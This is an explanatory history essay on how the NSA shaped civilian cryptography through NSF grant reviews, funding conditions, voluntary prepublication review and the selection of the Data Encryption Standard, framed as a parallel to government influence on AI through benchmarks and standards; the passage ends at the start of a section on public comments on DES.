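# Government influence through research grants and standards instead of publication bans: the NSA, the Data Encryption Standard, and AI benchmarks and standards

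## Why direct bans on publishing cryptography were hard to impose

A government can influence a technology by forbidding people to publish or sell it, or it can leave publication free and use its money and technical authority to favour some lines of work over others. The United States tried both methods early on with civilian cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers outside government. In the 1970s officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own, looked for ways to keep academic work on ciphers from spreading. They had few legal means of stopping a paper, but they had a say in which research the government funded and which cipher it adopted. Governments now use similar methods with artificial intelligence (AI) by funding research, writing guidance on how to test AI models and running tests themselves.

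The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, is a civilian agency that sets technical standards for the federal government. The National Science Foundation (NSF), also a civilian agency, is the main US funder of unclassified academic research.

### Ciphers, standards and benchmarks

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into one that outsiders cannot read, and for turning it back. The procedure can be public, but its users keep the key secret. The key is a string of binary digits (bits) that controls the procedure, so the same message comes out differently under different keys. An attacker who lacks the key can try every possible one, which is called a brute-force attack. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 10-bit key has 1,024 possible values, an 11-bit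 key has 2,048, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A long key does not help if a mathematical weakness in the procedure lets the attacker avoid trying every key.

A technical standard is a published specification that different manufacturers can follow so that their products work together. The Brooks Act of 1965 authorized NBS to set standards for the computers that federal agencies buy. Private firms may ignore these standards, but they seldom do so with ciphers. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), a history of the disputes between Stanford's cryptographers and the NSA, explains that vendors hesitate to build a non-standard cipher because it is harder to deploy and less likely to find buyers.

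An AI benchmark is a standardized test for comparing AI models. It usually consists of a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, and a rule for scoring the answers. Nobody has to use a given benchmark, and it isn't illegal to score poorly on one. But once researchers and customers compare models by a particular test, developers have a reason to improve what it measures.

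### The Meyer letter

Until the 1970s the NSA had cryptography largely to itself. The market for commercial ciphers was small, and the most advanced techniques were classified, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", the first public account of public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate securely. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key and keeps a matching key private, so strangers can communicate securely without doing so. Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material, but Stanford Magazine found in one of the NSA's internal histories that the agency regarded the technique as classified.

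In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to E. K. Gannet, a staff secretary at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published the Stanford work and planned a symposium at Cornell University that October with more papers on ciphers. Meyer wrote as a member of the IEEE and gave only his home address. He pointed to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which required exporters of weapons and other military goods to obtain a licence. The rules covered cipher equipment and technical data about it. Meyer reasoned that because journals go abroad and foreigners attend conferences, publishing a paper on ciphers could amount to exporting arms, and that many of the authors needed government approval first. He closed by warning that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect."

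Gannet passed the letter on to members without comment. Hellman took it to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded three days before the symposium that publication would be legal. Hellman remembered him adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their own results, but Schwartz advised against it, partly because they were not university employees and Stanford might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. The students at first wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

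By then journalists at *Science* had discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, and one of them, Deborah Shapley, suspected that the agency had found a deniable way of threatening academics. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff investigate, and its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written the letter "solely" on his own initiative and that no NSA official had prompted him. The four-page summary describes the interviews behind this finding only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check it. The finding does fit the account that Johnson, an NSA historian, later wrote from the agency's files. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998) reported that Meyer "took matters into his own hands". But it also reported that he had already been pressing the same legal argument inside the NSA, where officials were considering it among several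 ways to stop cryptography from going public.

The Senate staff found that the law discouraged research, though they found no government harassment of scientists. They listed six statutes, regulations and orders that people interpreted as applying to cryptology, and judged that their vagueness was "not conducive to creative scholarly work". A researcher could not know in advance whether a paper was lawful. Hellman had already asked, and he told Schwartz that NSA staff would not even say which areas to avoid.

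### The secrecy orders

The government had a stronger power over inventors who wanted patents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the Patent and Trademark Office to forbid applicants to disclose inventions if doing so might harm national security. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he revealed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein (1982) noted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office gave no reasons or end date and did not say how to appeal.

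An applicant could formally ask the patent office to rescind a secrecy order, most commonly on the ground that so much had already been published that nothing secret remained. Howard Bremer, patent counsel of the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, explained this procedure in July 1978 when he sent a colleague copies of a secrecy order and the notice lifting it. The *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) does not name Davida, but the university and the dates match. The foundation never used the procedure. Bremer believed that the Milwaukee administration had made its own approaches, after which the officials who had asked for the order agreed to drop it. They did so in June 1978.

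The other order applied to three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler. The NSA was divided over it, according to a declassified agency article that a reader quoted in the comments to Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's research directorate and the directorate that protects US communications both opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that the scrambler made clever use of well-known techniques, and that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepts foreign communications wanted the order. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, NSA director since July 1977, chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested it. The inventors protested, the press covered both cases, and the Patent Office withdrew the Seattle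 order in October 1978.

Even without the publicity, secrecy orders would have done little to keep academic cryptography secret. They affect only people who apply for patents, and a professor can publish in a journal without applying for one. Even when someone does apply, the same ideas may be in print by the time the Patent Office examines the application. New work also spread quickly through informal channels. After *Scientific American* described the RSA cipher, a public-key system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in August 1977, its inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

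### Why the law gave little support

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, made it hard to use the export rules against papers. American law distinguishes between punishing people for what they have published and making them get permission beforehand. Courts are especially suspicious of the second, called a prior restraint, because it lets an official suppress material before anyone has shown that it does harm. Requiring a licence for a scientific paper is a prior restraint in this sense.

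In May 1978, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, a Justice Department opinion for President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, concluded that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it restrained the publication of cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards. The opinion was advice within the executive branch, and no court had ruled on the point, but it made a prosecution on Meyer's theory seem much less likely.

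The opinion was narrower than its conclusion suggests. In 1984, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the 1978 analysis concerned information that private scientists had developed "independent of government supervision or support". Many leading cryptographers had government support. Hellman had an NSF grant, and the NSF and the Office of Naval Research had jointly funded the work on RSA. The opinion said little about what conditions the government might attach to its own money. It also left the government free to control exports of cipher equipment, which *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), a historian's account of US encryption policy, describes as a more promising target for regulation than publications.

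The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an example of a legal basis for secrecy. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. A federal court relied on this law to temporarily bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had drawn on public sources. The court lifted the injunction after a newspaper published similar information.

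No comparable statute existed for ciphers. An older law banned publishing information about diplomatic codes, but it did not make a mathematician's new idea a state secret. Schwartz found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented Hellman from publishing unclassified research. The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy provision may also have been weaker than it looked. *Export Control*, a legal history, says that courts have never decided whether the provision is constitutional, and argues that the government let the *Progressive* case lapse because it would almost certainly have lost. That is a guess, since the case ended without a final judgment. The government did win an injunction under the Act, however, and it never sought one against the cryptographers.

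### Inman's search for new powers

Inman had to deal with the Meyer affair within days of taking office, and a group of senior NSA officials gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or try to persuade companies and universities to cooperate. Some codebreakers favored doing nothing because they feared that a public argument would lead other countries, especially poorer ones, to buy better ciphers. A ban might therefore have drawn attention to the cryptography it was meant to hide.

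Inman first tried legislation. Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, circulated a draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act, which would have created a US Cryptologic Board with the power to restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Offenders would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival" and found no evidence that anyone seriously considered it. Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and Carter had just signed a directive that made the Commerce Department responsible for protecting unclassified information unrelated to defence, such as data on currency exchange. Hellman also saw a practical obstacle, because he said researchers facing such a law would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper.

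In January 1979 Inman gave what Johnson describes as the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned an association of military communications specialists of "serious dangers to our broad national interests" from the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information. He asked for a dialogue with academics but held that the government might sometimes have to restrict the most sensitive work. Foley quotes his reply to critics who thought the government already had too much power over civilian cryptography: "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little". Inman never got the power he wanted and settled for a system in which authors could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA. Decades later he told Stanford Magazine that the damage had been smaller than he feared, because for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted strong ciphers.

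### Forbidding and steering

A ban makes publication illegal, while steering influences which research people do or which method they adopt and leaves the alternatives legal. A scientist who loses a grant can look for another funder, and a company can sell a cipher that no standard recommends, though either may suffer serious losses. Steering is also harder to contest. Davida could show reporters a written order, but a funding agency often does not have to explain why it rejected a proposal, and outsiders may never learn whose advice it followed.

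Historians and participants disagree on whether the NSA planned to use research grants and standards as a replacement for the bans it could not get. According to Stanford Magazine, officials saw that the public would not support suppression and "turned instead" to research funding and national standards. The Senate staff, writing while these events were still under way, denied that the NSA had pressed the NSF to withhold grants. In Foley's account, the agency gave up censorship for cooperation and found that cooperation worked better.

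NSA officials were thinking about how to steer cryptography before anyone had tried to ban publication and failed. By Johnson's account, the agency had been in sporadic contact with the NSF about research proposals since the early 1970s, and two of its officials visited the foundation in April 1977, three months before Meyer wrote his letter. NBS had asked for the NSA's help with a government cipher even earlier, and some NSA officials saw at the time that a single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers. The NSA's own grant programme for cryptographers came later, but Wallerstein traces the proposal for it to a visit in September 1978 by Richard Atkinson, the director of the NSF. Although the failure of the bans did not create these channels of influence, it probably made them more valuable to the NSA.

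## How the NSA came to review research grants

Officials who award research grants can influence a project by deciding whether to fund it and by setting the grant's conditions. At the NSF, the funding decision depended largely on peer review, in which specialists judge a proposal's scientific quality. Between 1975 and the early 1980s, the NSA went from occasional contact with the NSF to regularly reviewing the cryptography proposals it received. The NSA also tried to take over two of them and started its own grant programme.

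### The claim of sole authority

In June 1975 a researcher who held an NSF grant and also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an official in the NSF's computer research division, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Weingarten put new grants in the field on hold and asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true. They replied six days later that they could find no such law. They had also asked the NSA's legal office, which knew of none.

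*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes this episode as an attempt by the NSA to stop all NSF grants for cryptology, but the evidence does not establish that. The claim came from a grantee, nobody showed that the NSA had sent him, and Wallerstein treats it as a grantee's inquiry. Still, a mistaken belief about the law had interrupted a civilian agency's grants for most of a week, although nobody in government had ordered it.

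### The agreement of 1977

Two years later, on 20 April 1977, NSA officials Cecil Corry and David Boak visited Weingarten and made a similar claim themselves. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work. Weingarten replied that he had already checked and that no directive covered research. The visitors dropped the point, apart from remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed. Wallerstein dates the visit to May, which is when the two sides wrote it up.

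The NSA's representatives also wanted to "coordinate", which Weingarten thought they did not define very well. He agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but he would not accept secret reviews, which he paraphrased in his notes as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." He explained that the foundation rejected proposals only for scientific reasons it could document. In a passage he marked as personal opinion, he guessed that the NSA wanted both to protect its secrets and to keep control of the field now that banks and the postal service were beginning to need ciphers. He thought any dealings between the two agencies should be formal.

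The agencies soon gave different accounts of their agreement. In May, Corry thanked John Pasta, who ran the NSF's mathematical and computer sciences division, for his willingness to cooperate in "considering the security implications of grant applications in this field". Pasta told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. In a November letter to Corry, he wrote that the NSF would send the NSA copies of proposals that dealt explicitly with cryptology. The NSA could comment on their technical content, and the NSF would file each comment as a review. Applicants who asked would receive the full text of every review without the reviewer's name.

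Under these terms, an NSA reviewer who wanted to stop a project had to raise a scientific objection that the applicant could read and answer. Pierce concludes that the arrangement gave the NSA control of NSF cryptology funding, and that its purpose was to find threats to national security. Corry had claimed this purpose, but Pasta had rejected it. Pasta's letter, which Pierce cites, offered only technical review, and the NSF kept the right to fund a project over the NSA's objections. By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSF's other divisions were informally following the same practice.

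The NSA gained early notice of what academics planned, though its reviewers could miss an important project. They saw the grant application by Ronald Rivest of MIT that led to the RSA cipher, but its wording was so general that they returned it without comment. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway quoted this account from the NSA's internal history in a 2015 essay, and ianG (2015) reposted the passage to a mailing list in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*. Inman later visited the director of the Office of Naval Research, which had also funded the RSA work, to ask the office to commit to coordinating all such proposals with the NSA in future. Johnson reports that Pasta refused to give the agency any control over future NSF grants because he believed academic freedom was at stake.

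### Atkinson's proposal

The 1977 agreement did not settle what the NSF should do with a good proposal that touched on something secret. Atkinson, the foundation's director, discussed this on his visit to the NSA in September 1978. A few days later he wrote to Inman, suggesting that the NSA sponsor a small programme of unclassified university research, costing perhaps two or three million dollars a year. He explained that when an agency with a practical mission supported an area of basic research, the NSF could often cut its own support there by a corresponding amount.

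Wallerstein reports that Atkinson wanted to raise total support for cryptographic research and also to separate the areas that each agency would fund. These aims did not fit together easily. If the NSF withdrew as the NSA moved in, total support might not rise, and researchers would have exchanged a civilian funder for an intelligence agency. Inman took the offer to be about the second aim, and replied that the proposal for the NSA to "assume responsibility for much of that work" was "most attractive". Atkinson wrote again in December to ask how the preparations were going, but the two agencies never held the meetings that would have set up the programme.

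### The Adleman and Rivest proposals

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about two proposals, one from Rivest and one from Leonard Adleman, who had invented the RSA cipher with Rivest and Adi Shamir. The NSA had reviewed both and decided that publishing the results openly would probably do serious harm to national security. Inman proposed that the two men contact the NSA about funding.

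On 14 August an NSF official, Bruce Barnes, told Adleman by telephone that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes called it an "interagency matter". Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the NSF was willing to support his work on chip design and on the difficulty of problems in number theory, but not his work on cryptography. Inman called the next day and offered to have the NSA pay for it.

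Adleman told *Science* that he would not accept NSA money "in the present climate". He had applied to the NSF and did not want even an implicit commitment to an intelligence agency. He feared that if the NSA decided to classify his results and he refused, it could cut off his funds and leave him no way to appeal. Rivest was in less immediate difficulty because he had mistakenly applied to renew his grant a year early. But he was shocked that the agency wanted to fund Adleman's project, which he regarded as basic computer science. Adleman's research concerned what makes a computation easy or hard. The security of RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, so the boundary between computer science and cryptography was unclear.

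Inman's explanation to *Science* was less alarming than his letters. He said that the NSA was ready to start funding research and that these two proposals looked like good ones to begin with. He may have been sincere, but he had also told the NSF that publishing the results would be dangerous. An agency that believed this would have reason to want a say in their publication, which was what Adleman feared.

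The offer also bypassed the rule against unexplained rejections, because the NSA had asked the NSF only to let another agency pay, not to turn anyone down. Landau explains that the NSF, short of money, had always left a proposal to a mission agency that wanted to fund it. An offer of money could therefore remove a project from the NSF as effectively as a bad review, without giving the applicant any scientific criticism to answer.

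Two years earlier, staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had found that the NSA had not pressured the NSF to withhold grants, though some NSA officials had voiced concern about certain ones. According to the staff, the foundation accepted NSA reviewers because it knew of no other competent cryptologists in the government, and it remained as willing as before to fund good proposals. The finding is plausible for the period it covers, since Weingarten and Pasta had held to their terms, but it predates the letters of 1980 and so does not cover any later pressure. Inman's letters come closer to pressure than anything in the 1977 correspondence, because they named two proposals, gave national security as the reason and led the NSF to withhold part of a grant, at least for a time.

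The staff recommended that the NSF decide what authority it had to consider national security when it judged proposals, a question Corry and Pasta had disagreed on. They also suggested that the two agencies discuss whether the NSA should join the peer review process, although Pasta had already promised to treat the NSA's comments as reviews. The NSF was still working out a policy when Inman's letters arrived.

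### The terms of Adleman's award

The NSF had no power to classify information. Under a 1978 executive order by President Carter, if an employee or contractor of such an agency produced something that seemed to need classification, the agency had to send it to one that could classify it. Donald Langenberg, the NSF's acting director, applied this principle to grants in a letter to *Science* and *Nature* in November 1980. He wrote that the foundation would keep funding cryptography, coordinate with the NSA and encourage it to build its own programme. The foundation would also tighten its reporting requirements to learn of results that might need classification.

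Langenberg expected such cases to be very rare. His policy grew out of a dispute over a few cryptography proposals, but it applied to every field the NSF supported. The Christian Science Monitor objected to this breadth in *A threat to US research freedom?* and added that scientists had never had the chance to debate the policy.

On 9 December 1980 the NSF approved Adleman's grant. The award letter, which Wallerstein reprints, imposed four duties on him:

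- He had to tell the NSF immediately about any data or results that might require classification.
- Before publishing or circulating "potentially classifiable" results, he had to give the NSF the option of reviewing them.
- He had to hold back publication during the review, provided that the government finished it within sixty days of receiving the material.
- If the government classified the results, he had to help secure all related notes and papers.

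Adleman's duty to wait lapsed if the reviewers missed the sixty-day limit, which protected him from an indefinite delay. The letter was much less precise about when the process began. Adleman had to recognize results that might need classification, but he had no access to the NSA's secrets and could not know which of his theorems resembled something the agency used or attacked. A cautious researcher would have reported a great deal, because reporting little risked breaking the terms of the grant.

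These conditions resembled the prepublication review that Inman had been unable to get from Congress, but they had a different legal basis. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion against licensing papers had concerned scientists who worked independently of the government. Pierce explains that the executive branch generally needs authority from Congress to restrain a private publication, unless the author has a contract or employment relationship with the government. He cites *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review. A court might not have treated a professor with a research grant like an intelligence officer, but Adleman, unlike an independent author, had agreed to the award's terms by accepting it.

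When Rivest's turn came, MIT objected that the wording conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. It also considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. That practice gave the NSA a chance to respond but left MIT free to publish. After negotiating with the NSF, MIT accepted a revised reporting requirement, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981. Wallerstein does not give the revised wording, so it is unclear how much MIT gained.

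In April 1982 President Reagan issued an executive order that made part of this arrangement general policy. It extended the rule on employees and contractors to "grantees", who now had to protect any information they believed required classification. As Wallerstein points out, this left researchers to make the first judgment about whether their own work was sensitive.

### The NSA as a funder

In December 1981, Congress gave the NSA explicit authority to make research grants. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code as the *Cryptologic research grant program*, lets the agency's director fund cryptologic research by private individuals and institutions. The director may approve an application only after determining that the award would be "clearly consistent with the national security".

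At the NSF, the NSA's reviewers had to justify an objection on scientific grounds, and the foundation could overrule them. In its own programme, the NSA could fund a proposal only if the director made a positive finding about national security, however good the science was. The agency could also choose its topics, set conditions and decide whether to renew a grant. It continued to read the proposals that researchers sent to the NSF, so it could see which projects it might want to take over.

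A panel that advised the NSF on mathematics and computing warned in July 1981 that the foundation's tight budget might soon let the NSA dominate cryptography, and it recommended that the Commerce Department fund the field as well. Researchers with several possible funders would be less exposed to the preferences of any one of them.

The early figures do not suggest that the NSA had taken over. The agency made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year, and Landau counted four grants about two years after the controversy. Even Hellman was among the first to apply to the NSA's programme. Over the same period, cryptology proposals to the NSF rose by ten percent, as did proposals in other areas of theoretical computer science. The two agencies also made one award jointly. Landau thought it too early to tell whether the NSA's involvement would discourage research, and a count of proposals could not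 show whether applicants had changed their topics.

### The "wedge"

A 1981 NSA history of communications security, originally classified Secret, discusses using government money to restrain academics. It describes the government's leverage over researchers as "rather limited". The NSA had made a halfhearted attempt to compare cryptology with nuclear weapons, but the public did not see cryptology as similarly dangerous. After the agency declassified more of the history, Bartl (2015) shared transcribed passages in a mailing-list post, *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*.

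The author then described research funding as "another wedge, which as yet has not been driven" with much force. The government funded almost all serious unclassified research in cryptography, through the NSF, the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. The NSA supplied only a little of the money. In principle, the government could have made restraint a condition of nearly every grant in the field.

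The author thought the background of the people who administered the grants had "blunted" the wedge. Most came from universities, believed in research outside government and sympathized with worries about academic freedom. The record at the NSF fits this explanation. Weingarten refused secret reviews and Pasta refused to judge security implications, though no statute required either refusal. The passage is good evidence that NSA officials saw funding as possible leverage. It does not show that they planned to use it, and the tool it describes had so far had little effect.

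Rogaway reports a similar refusal in 1996, when he says the NSA tried to stop the NSF from giving him a CAREER award, a grant for researchers early in their careers. Dana Latch, the NSF programme manager, turned the request down and was annoyed enough to tell him about it. If Rogaway's recollection of what Latch told him is accurate, the NSA was still trying to influence individual grants in the 1990s.

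The protection depended on who funded the research, and the funders have changed. Rogaway examined papers at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, that acknowledged outside funding from US sources. Fewer than 15 percent of them named the Defense Department from 2000 to 2010. The share rose to 25 percent in 2011 and 65 percent from 2012 to 2015. Rogaway says the NSA advises other defence agencies on cryptography grants, and he believes that military funding redirects research. The acknowledgments can't confirm this, because they don't show what the same researchers would have studied with other funding.

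### The Public Cryptography Study Group

While the agencies argued over grants, Inman was also looking for a way to see papers before publication, including those on research done without government money. Early in his time as director, he had visited the University of California at Berkeley and spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf". Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman were telling the truth. They began discussing compromises, and the faculty asked for an honest broker. Atkinson suggested the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, and offered NSF money to pay for the work.

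The council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel. Heyman was a co-chairman, and Hellman and George Davida, whose patent application had received a secrecy order in 1978, took part. The members neither sought nor received security clearances, so they could not examine the secrets that the NSA wanted to protect. They therefore accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis.

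The group first considered a mandatory system, which the NSA supported. Authors would have had to submit every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined it, before publication. Pierce describes two versions of the NSA's proposal, one based on review in advance and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Both would have made it a crime to publish material "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security" without a licence. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion had allowed that mandatory review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

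The members rejected the mandatory system, partly because they thought they had been unable to assess the need for secrecy. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, and in early 1981 they recommended a trial of one. The NSA would consult the professional societies about which subjects to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each manuscript promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member committee, two chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

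Hellman voted for the plan. Johnson calls his vote unlikely and notes that Inman had lobbied him privately, but also reports that Hellman and other academics had come to accept that the NSA had a legitimate interest in their work. Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working cipher systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the government would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He wrote that the NSA should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way ...". The NSF's advisory panel sided with him in July 1981, calling the proposed system "unnecessary" and "unprecedented".

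Wallerstein reported in 1982 that authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing at about the same time, counts 35 papers and says the agency wanted "minor changes" in two. Johnson likewise found that reviewers had asked for very few changes. In one case the NSA helped lift a secrecy order from a patent application by Shamir, who thanked the agency.

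Pierce nevertheless considered the system a failure, and quoted a judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the 46 submissions, a substantial share of the work in a field that Wallerstein estimated at a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. Pierce was right, however, that the system could not give the NSA the uniform review it wanted. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to send their papers to the NSA but did not check whether they had. The number of problem papers may also have been low partly because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit.

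The NSA complained that a single "blockbuster" paper could do great damage. Because authors submitted their work to the journal and the agency at the same time, a major discovery might reach outside readers before the NSA had finished reviewing it. The agency expected this danger to grow as more people entered the field. Voluntary review worked best with authors who were already willing to cooperate and gave the NSA no way to stop those who were not.

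### The 1985 directive

The dispute over cryptography had by then become part of a wider argument about Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of US technology, but that open scientific communication had contributed little. The panel also recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), and Adleman's award had contained such a clause.

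President Reagan's administration adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government must use classification. Agencies must decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, and review their grants periodically afterward. They may restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research only as federal statutes provide.

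Under this policy the government, rather than the researcher, had to make the first judgment about whether a project was too sensitive to publish, before the work began. An agency could classify such a project, and the researcher could then decline the money. If the agency left the project unclassified, it could not use the grant to demand a sixty-day wait like the one Adleman had accepted, unless a statute allowed it. The periodic reviews still left some uncertainty, because an agency could change its mind during the research.

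Scientists mostly welcomed the directive. An American Institute of Physics (AIP) editorial in *Physics Today*, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone but added that its value would have to be shown in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the text and in the memorandum that accompanied it to cabinet officers. The directive's exception for statutes was broad, since Congress had already passed laws on arms exports and secret inventions.

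NSDD-189 limited what the government could demand of researchers after it had funded them, but it set no rule about which unclassified projects the government should fund. The NSA could still comment on proposals to the NSF and offer to pay for the ones that interested it. In the NSA's own grant programme, the agency's director had to find that each award was consistent with national security before approving it.

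## How the government chose the Data Encryption Standard

A technical standard could affect what a whole market bought, so it offered the NSA broader influence than reviewing grants one project at a time. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its unclassified data, making it the first publicly available cipher with a US government endorsement. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) ran the selection and the Secretary of Commerce gave the final approval, but both depended on the NSA to judge whether a cipher was secure.

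### Why NBS turned to the NSA

NBS started a computer security programme in 1972, using its authority under the Brooks Act. Federal agencies were putting more and more records about citizens on computers, and Congress was moving towards the Privacy Act of 1974. NBS thought written guidance would be enough for some problems, such as the physical security of computer rooms. Encryption needed a standard because two computers can exchange encrypted data only if both use the same cipher, as two NBS officials who worked on DES explain in *The Data Encryption Standard* (Smid and Branstad, 1988).

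About 150 manufacturers around the world already sold cipher equipment, but hardly any customers could tell whether it was secure. Ruth Davis, who directed the computer institute at the National Bureau of Standards, called this a "buyer beware" market at a conference in February 1977. Her talk appears in the bureau's proceedings, *Computer Security and the Data Encryption Standard* (1978).

NBS was little better able to judge than the customers were. It counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA, about 35 of them at universities, in a background paper reprinted in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977). NBS found four or five colleges that taught the subject, only elementary textbooks, and no professional society to consult. Nearly all the experts within the government worked for the NSA, as the NSF also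 believed.

Staff from NBS and the NSA met in February 1973. NBS asked the NSA to evaluate any ciphers NBS received, and to supply one if none arrived. Dennis Branstad left the NSA in 1973 to lead the NBS project, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by William Burr, and Johnson reports that NSA scientists moved back and forth between the two agencies. NBS therefore had staff who could follow the NSA's reasoning, but they were weighing the advice of an agency they had worked for.

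NSA officials disagreed about whether to help. A good public cipher would protect American data, but foreigners could use it too. Some officials shared the long-held view of Frank Rowlett, a veteran American codebreaker, that protecting one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Censors blacked out the opposing argument before they released Johnson's history.

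### The two public calls

On 15 May 1973 NBS published a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, asking for ciphers. Each cipher needed a complete and unambiguous specification that would not favour any supplier or user. Its security had to depend only on keeping the key secret, so that NBS could publish everything else.

In December 1973 the NSA reported that none of the submissions to NBS was suitable. Davis recalled that many mathematicians had proposed to develop a cipher, which was not what NBS had asked for. The entry with the best theoretical foundation, written in pencil on a sheet of paper, was unusable because it required the sender and receiver to share an infinitely long tape of random characters.

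The NSA then began designing a cipher itself. By Johnson's account, it stopped after Howard Rosenblum, its deputy director for research and engineering, learned of work at IBM. An IBM researcher, Horst Feistel, had developed a family of ciphers called Lucifer, and in 1971 a London bank had asked IBM how to secure its cash dispensers. Walter Tuchman led the IBM group that was adapting Lucifer for general use. The NSA gave him a security clearance and worked with him on the modification.

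The Office of Technology Assessment (1987), a research agency of Congress, describes another contact between the NSA and IBM in *The Data Encryption Standard*. When IBM applied for patents, the NSA reviewed its ciphers to decide whether to classify them. The NSA chose not to, and suggested that IBM modify one and submit it to NBS. By either account, the NSA helped bring about the submission that it later evaluated.

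NBS published its second call on 27 August 1974 and this time received several ciphers. Davis thought some were too specialized and others ineffective. Only IBM's showed "great merit". In October the NSA told NBS that one submission was acceptable. NBS was formally free to disagree, but it had no other evaluator of comparable skill and only one candidate that had passed, so in practice it could either take IBM's cipher or start again.

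Outsiders could read both calls for proposals and, later, the winning cipher, but not the NSA's evaluation. In 1976 Hellman was still asking NBS to disclose the ciphers it had rejected. Without those ciphers, outsiders could not check whether IBM's entry was the best.

### Publication and comments

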